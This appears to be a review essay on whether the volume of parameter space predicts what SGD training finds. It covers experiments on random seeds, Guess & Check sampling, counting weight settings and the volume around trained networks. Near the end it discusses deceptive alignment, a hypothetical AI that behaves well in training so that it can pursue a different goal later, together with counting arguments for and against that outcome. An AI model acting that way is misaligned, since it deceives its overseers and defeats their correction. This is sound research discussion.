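Language models trained with different random seeds, which usually set the initial weights and the order of the data, often have nearly the same average score. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks. Models with such similar averages can still disagree on many questions, since two models that each answer 54% of questions correctly might both be right on as few as 8% of them.

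Even accuracy can vary sharply between runs on particular skills. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with 80 different sets of random weights, then trained each version on news text with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some versions scored near zero because they never learned the answer format, while the rest scored at least as well as random guessing. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. Every version of the model with 1.5 billion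 parameters learned the format.

A few seeds can easily miss such a split. If 90% of runs succeed, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time. But the Qwen2.5 runs were short and used a decaying learning rate, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared individual answers across 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar within each size, except in two runs of the largest model whose loss had suddenly spiked. They measured agreement on multiple-choice answers by Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. With four equally common answers, κ = 0.5 means that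 two models choose the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Some of the disagreement may come from questions on which both models are close to guessing.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of these runs at each size. They compared the probabilities that the models give to the next token (a word or part of a word), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The models went through four phases:

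1. Until about step 16, all of them gave nearly equal probability to every token.
2. Until step 256, they learned how common each token is and became more alike.
3. Until step 2,000, they began to use context, each in a different way, and moved apart even as their predictions improved.
4. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

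Untrained models agree because they have learned nothing yet, so the early agreement has nothing to do with exploration. At the end of training, the models agreed well on common tokens and function words such as "the", but they disagreed more on rare tokens than they had before training.

The late convergence of larger models is also ambiguous. As Fehlauer and colleagues note, models that matched the distribution of the training text perfectly would all give the same predictions, so closer agreement may mean only that larger models fit the data better. Attention patterns, meaning how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, offer some support for this explanation. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares each of the 50 runs with the average of the other nine of its size. On natural text, the agreement score was 0.78 for the smallest models,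 0.95 at 160 million parameters and 0.94 at 410 million. In a broader group of models, agreement fell from 0.83 on real text to 0.60 on random tokens, where the training data constrain the models much less.

Differences between seeds can also come from the evaluation. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), researchers tested models by sampling 32 responses at a time and sorting problems by difficulty. The resulting sets of problems overlapped by 0.751 between seeds, but by only 0.798 between two tests of the same model. Sampling alone therefore reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds. The comparison by Fehlauer and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses the predicted probabilities directly.

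Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how often models with 1 billion parameters refused each of about 3,200 harmful requests, then correlated these rates between models. They corrected for sampling noise and separated the effect of the initial weights from that of the rest of training. The correlation was 0.985 for models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run and 0.814 for models from different pretraining seeds.

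They then repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, with the same initial weights and data order. The runs differed only in hardware, software and small variations in how graphics processors carry out calculations, but the correlation between the resulting models was only 0.844. In a separate comparison, the correlation was 0.822 for models from runs that shared only their initial weights and 0.823 for models from runs that shared neither the weights nor the data order.

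In these tests, the initial weights had no detectable effect on the models' refusals, as one would expect if their influence fades during training. But small differences that grow early in training would produce the same result without any later exploration. The comparison of initial weights also involved only four pretraining runs, and Chang and colleagues did not test whether a single run would eventually show the range of behavior found across separate runs.

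## Whether volume in parameter space predicts what training finds

Researchers can test the volume hypothesis without following any run for long. If one function takes up 90% of the volume of parameters that fit the training data and another takes up the other 10%, about nine in ten training runs should end at the first function.

Even if they do, individual runs may not have explored parameter space, as in the earlier example of linear regression with surplus weights. Suppose 90% of the starting points lead downhill to the first function and 10% to the second. Gradient descent without noise then produces the two functions in the predicted proportions, but each run goes straight to one and never visits the other.

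The volume of low-loss parameters that compute a function can differ from the volume of the function's basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If runs mixed, so that where they ended did not depend on where they started, the basin's volume would not matter. In short runs, the basin's volume determines how often training finds the function, so the volume of low-loss parameters predicts this only if the two volumes are roughly proportional.

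A mismatch between volume and frequency is more informative than a match. If every run had mixed into a Gibbs distribution, functions with equal loss would appear in proportion to their volumes. A mismatch therefore means that the runs had not mixed, or that they had mixed into some other distribution, and neither possibility refutes ergodicity as such.

### How often SGD finds each function

Mingard and colleagues compared the frequencies of individual functions. They defined a function by the labels a network gives to 100 test images, so with two classes there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. In their main experiment, they used 10,000 examples to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times from random weights, stopped each run after the first pass with no training errors, and counted how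 often each function appeared.

For comparison, they needed the probability that random weights compute each function, given that the weights fit the training data. Drawing random weights until some fit 10,000 examples would take far too long, so they drew a million functions from the posterior of a Gaussian process, which exactly describes the outputs of random networks with infinitely wide layers.

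The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior sample. In each sample, a few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability, and a function's probability under SGD was typically within a factor of ten of its posterior probability. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews, though the agreement was weaker where they had to make further approximations to the posterior.

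The agreement is less remarkable than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates on single images gives an estimate of a function's probability. To a good approximation, the experiment therefore compares 100 error rates. SGD and the posterior agree because networks trained by SGD and networks sampled from the posterior tend to misclassify the same images.

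The agreement was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training examples random labels. On 50 test images, the average error was 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for the posterior. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior, but only 24.3% of the training runs. They explain that wrong labels reduce the differences in volume, so other influences on training matter more.

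Volume also cannot explain the effect of training settings, since a function's volume does not depend on the batch size. With the Adam optimizer, the average error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at 512 reduced the error to 2.14%.

Mingard and colleagues do not infer from these results that SGD reaches a steady state. They warn that analogies with statistical mechanics may hold only on prohibitively long time scales, and they stopped each run as soon as it fitted the data. They prefer to compare SGD to evolution, where a search tends to find common structures first. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, larger volumes probably have larger basins of attraction, so a short run is likely to land in a large basin.

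### Drawing weights until they fit

With very small datasets, one can sample the real network instead of an approximation. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) used a procedure called Guess & Check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. If random networks labeled images like coin flips, fitting n examples from two classes would take about 2ⁿ attempts, or about four billion for 32 examples. The experiments therefore used 2 to 32 examples from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10.

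The network, a version of LeNet with more than 10,000 weights, could classify every training example correctly and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet the randomly drawn networks were about as accurate on the test images as networks trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues took this as evidence that volume alone can produce generalization.

Chiang and colleagues got this result by comparing only networks with similar losses, after rescaling the weights so that a network could not lower its loss just by having larger weights. Without this restriction, SGD did much better than the random networks, because most of them had higher losses. The restriction is reasonable for isolating the effect of volume, since a Gibbs distribution would favor low losses too. But a network drawn at random from all those that fit the data is still a poor guide to what SGD finds.

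Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the apparent agreement to how Chiang and colleagues initialized the network. Drawing each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 gives a network large outputs, so once it labels every training example correctly, the cross-entropy loss is already close to zero, the gradients are tiny, and training practically stops.

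Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with Guess & Check, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initialization, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for Guess & Check. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess & Check's accuracy hardly changed, because scaling a layer's weights by a positive constant scales a ReLU network's outputs without changing which class scores higher.

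In another experiment, they started SGD from networks found by Guess & Check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but further training almost always improved their test accuracy, and the final networks resembled those from ordinary SGD. This is direct evidence about the invariant measure, and it does not depend on how fast SGD mixes. If SGD left the uniform distribution over fitting networks unchanged, the average test accuracy would have stayed the same.

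A defender of the volume hypothesis could reply that the relevant distribution is not uniform over the networks that fit the data, because SGD keeps lowering the loss after training error reaches zero. Peleg and Hein partly address this objection. After one pass through the data, SGD networks had losses similar to those of the random networks, and at equal loss the SGD networks were still more accurate.

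Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the network, using up to 32 training examples. Wider networks did better under SGD, but width made little difference to Guess & Check or to the probability that a random network fits the data, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Extra layers made random networks less accurate and either harmed SGD or made no difference to it, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They expect depth to help when there is more data, but they cannot test this with Guess & Check.

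Theoretical results on depth are different. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, where a product of matrices must reproduce some known data. They proved that Guess & Check generalizes worse as the matrices get wider, and that it does worse than gradient descent in this setting. But they also proved that it generalizes better as the number of matrices (the depth) grows. So even in simple models, how well volume predicts generalization depends on the architecture.

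### From 30 to 600 training examples

Results on larger datasets seemed to support the volume hypothesis. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used molecular simulation methods to estimate the volume of parameter space at each combination of training loss and test performance. Networks from the largest low-loss volumes generally did better on test data than networks trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues call this a high-entropy advantage, where entropy is the logarithm of volume, and found it stronger in narrow networks.

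Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues used many more. Pakman and colleagues studied dataset sizes in between, using networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1. A network with N such weights has 2ᴺ possible settings, so volume becomes a count of settings. Their task is to find g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

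Their networks have between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, far too many to list all the settings. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that learns g as it goes:

1. Flip a few weights and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates of g.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by a factor f greater than 1.
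4. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f by its square root and continue.

Suppose 1,000 times as many settings give 70% test accuracy as give 80%. An ordinary random walk would spend nearly all its time at 70%. In this walk, each visit to 70% raises the estimate of how many settings give that accuracy, which makes the next visit less likely. The visits even out when the estimate for 70% is 1,000 times the estimate for 80%, which is the true ratio. The walk can therefore estimate the number of settings even when they are so rare that random sampling would never find them. The longest calculation still took 645 hours.

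Pakman and colleagues applied the method to three convolutional networks on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, with all ten classes. For each, they compared the test accuracy that gradient training reached with the most common test accuracy among parameter settings that fit every training example. The table shows how many percentage points higher gradient training scored.

| Data and network | SGD, 30 examples | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 | Full-batch, 30 | Full-batch, 300 | Full-batch, 600 |
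|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

SGD's lead is smaller at 600 examples than at 30 in every row. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data grow, which would explain why the earlier experiments disagreed. The trend is less clear between 300 and 600 examples, where SGD's lead grew in three of the six networks. It grew by about one point at most, while accuracy often varied by several points between runs.

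Part of the narrowing also comes from both methods getting closer to 100% accuracy. On MNIST, random networks made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch networks at 30 examples and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many at 600, so by this measure the advantage of gradient training grew. On Fashion-MNIST it shrank, with the ratio falling from 1.5–1.7 to 1.2–1.6.

A smaller lead in accuracy also doesn't necessarily make the trained networks more typical. Pakman and colleagues found that the distribution of test accuracy among fitting networks narrowed as they added data. If the distribution is roughly a bell curve, a lead half as large is just as improbable when the curve is also half as wide. At 600 examples, networks several points more accurate than the peak may still occupy a tiny fraction of the volume. In that case, volume can predict accuracy to within about ten points and still be a very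 poor predictor of which networks training finds.

Binary weights make the count possible, but they remove several features of ordinary training, including small steps, curvature and flat valleys along which weights could drift. Every weight vector has the same length, and the count requires no choice of coordinates or prior. The gradient training was also unusual because it used Adam to adjust hidden real-valued weights and then rounded them to −1 or 1. It is unknown whether the lead would keep shrinking in networks with continuous weights and millions of examples. The earlier experiments differed in more than the amount of data, so dataset size may explain only part of their disagreement.

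### The volume around one trained network

For larger networks, researchers measure the neighborhood of one trained network instead of the whole low-loss region. Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained weights and move in a random direction until the network's output probabilities have changed by a set amount, an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01. If r is the distance traveled and the network has n weights, the volume of the neighborhood is

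V = Vₙ × (average of rⁿ over all directions),

where Vₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The formula assumes that one can reach every point of the neighborhood from the center in a straight line without leaving it.

The power n makes this average hard to estimate. With a million weights, a direction in which r is 1% longer counts about 10⁴³²¹ times as much. The directions with the largest r therefore make up nearly all of the average, and a random sample almost never includes them. Scherlis and Belrose use the average squared gradients that Adam stores during training to identify flat directions, sample those more often, and correct for the oversampling. The method is right on average and never gives a negative volume, so a huge overestimate is very unlikely. If two versions give different results, the larger one is probably closer to the truth.

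Moving in some directions in parameter space has no effect on the outputs, which would make the volume infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by its probability under the distribution that generates the initial weights, so the volume becomes the chance that a randomly initialized network would already behave like the trained one. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate this chance at one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or roughly one in 400 billion per weight.

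This number alone doesn't show whether volume guides training, since any other network that performs as well might be even rarer. It is more useful to compare networks that fit the same data. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" copy that they also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned copy ended with the smaller volume, as the hypothesis predicts, but it had the larger volume for about the first 30,000 steps. The volume around a network usually shrank during training as the network learned more.

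They consider the results broadly consistent with a version of the hypothesis that compares whole basins. Random initialization distributes runs fairly among the basins, so no run has to cross from one to another, and SGD need not sample by volume within each basin. They also describe a more decisive test, which would measure the volume of a behavior's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. This volume corresponds almost exactly to the probability that training produces the behavior.

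Poisoned networks are deliberately bad solutions, but Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, compared trained networks with better ones. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits also fits any 60 of them, so it is one of the solutions that training on those 60 could find. In their experiments, training on 60 digits gave a test accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for the full dataset. They asked why training on the small dataset never produces the better network.

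Fan and colleagues measured the region around each network in which the loss on the small dataset stays below 0.1. Networks trained on little data had much larger regions than those trained on more data. This suggests that SGD was unlikely to find the accurate solutions because they were sharp and their regions were small. Adding examples shrinks all the regions, but it shrinks those of the poor solutions faster, until a better solution has the largest region. For one MNIST network, the longest distance to the edge of the region fell by about a third for each tenfold increase in data.

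These results support a link between volume and what training finds, but they count against the usual view that solutions with larger volumes generalize better. On the same small dataset, the solution with the larger volume generalized worse. Fan and colleagues also confirmed that adding mislabeled examples produces solutions with small volumes, so a small volume doesn't indicate a good solution either.

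The exceptions were arithmetic modulo 97 and a two-dimensional problem with spiral-shaped data. In both, training on a large enough dataset found solutions with less volume than those from still larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many such small solutions, with a large combined volume. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because a test would require knowing the number of solutions as well as the size of each, and the method measures only the size.

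The same gap appears in studies of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize only much later. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare the delay to the slow settling of a glass. In their account, gradient training "cools" the network too quickly and traps it in solutions that do not generalize. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes the same networks as staying in a low-volume state for a long time, although high-volume states are accessible and more probable. If so, volume predicts where the network ends up, but not where it is after a training run of ordinary length.

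Fan and colleagues found the opposite trend in their grokking experiment. As they extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes, test accuracy rose sharply while the volume around the network steadily fell. Both findings can be right, because the earlier one concerns the total volume of all networks with a given performance, while this one concerns the volume around a single network. Generalizing solutions could each have little volume around them but be very numerous. Measuring both volumes for the same network would test this explanation.

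### Counting arguments in AI safety

Some predictions about the goals of future AI systems rest on similar reasoning. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considers a system that behaves well in training only because it has worked out that this will let it pursue a different goal later. Such a system could have the same training loss as one that has the intended goal, so predicting which of them training will produce requires knowing what makes training more likely to find some solutions than others of equal loss.

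Hubinger considers deception likely whether path dependence is low or high. If it is low, different runs arrive at the same kind of solution whatever happens early in training, so one can compare the finished systems without following how training reached them. Hubinger argues that deceptive systems are easier to specify, because almost any long-term goal would give such a system a reason to behave well in training, whereas only a narrow set of goals matches the intended one. A preference for fast computation would count against deceptive systems, however. If path dependence is high, the order of learning matters, for example whether a system acquires the intended goal before it understands how its training works.

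Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized this kind of reasoning, mainly a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks never generalize, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both. That prediction failed in the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, where trained networks got about two of 100 test images wrong. A function picked at random would get about 50 wrong, and only about one in 10²⁵ of the 10³⁰ possible labelings has three errors or fewer.

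This criticism depends only on training being more likely to find some functions than others, which every experiment in this section confirms. It does not depend on how training explores parameter space.

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings or programs rather than functions. Counting this way gives simple functions far more weight and correctly predicts that networks generalize. On this view, the open question is whether deceptive or well-intentioned systems take up more of parameter space.

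The reply needs only the premise that, over many runs, the chance of ending at a solution is proportional to its volume. This is weaker than ergodicity, because a single run can depend on its starting point and visit only one solution. The premise would still give the right odds for someone who trains a system once. Low path dependence is a stronger condition, since it also requires separate runs to end with the same kind of system. The evidence from language models is mixed on whether this happens. Models from separate pretraining runs refused similar harmful requests, but the correlation of about 0.8 leaves room for real differences.

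The experiments on volume support the weaker premise only in part. Volume predicts some results of training well, but two studies, one by Peleg and Hein and one by Pakman and colleagues, found large departures from it when data were scarce. The data constrain very little how a system would behave in situations that its training never tested, so volume may be least reliable there. The departures are also not always reassuring. SGD generalized better than random sampling in those two studies, but worse than the posterior when Mingard and colleagues randomized some of the labels.

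Carlsmith also offers a looser argument, which does not assign equal probabilities. Many different goals could lead a system to deceive its developers, so without a specific reason to think that training avoids them all, the possibility deserves serious weight. Belrose and Pope answer that networks already generalize in useful ways, and that this is evidence of a strong bias against such goals. Their answer assumes that a bias seen on ordinary tasks extends to a system's goals.

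The argument from high path dependence holds only if early events in training have lasting effects, which is the opposite of ergodicity. The experiments in which a network is copied partway through training and the copies are trained separately support this for the parameters, at least over a normal training run. They do not show which goals would form first.

None of the experiments measured the volume of parameter space that gives a network a particular goal. They grouped networks by their labels for test images, their accuracy or their output probabilities. *QAPR 4 inductive biases*, a review of research on what networks tend to learn, illustrates the problem with theories that list the functions a new network can learn most easily. Those functions are easy to rank by frequency, or how rapidly they vary, but hard to rank by how much they would incline the network towards a particular preference,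 such as liking geese.
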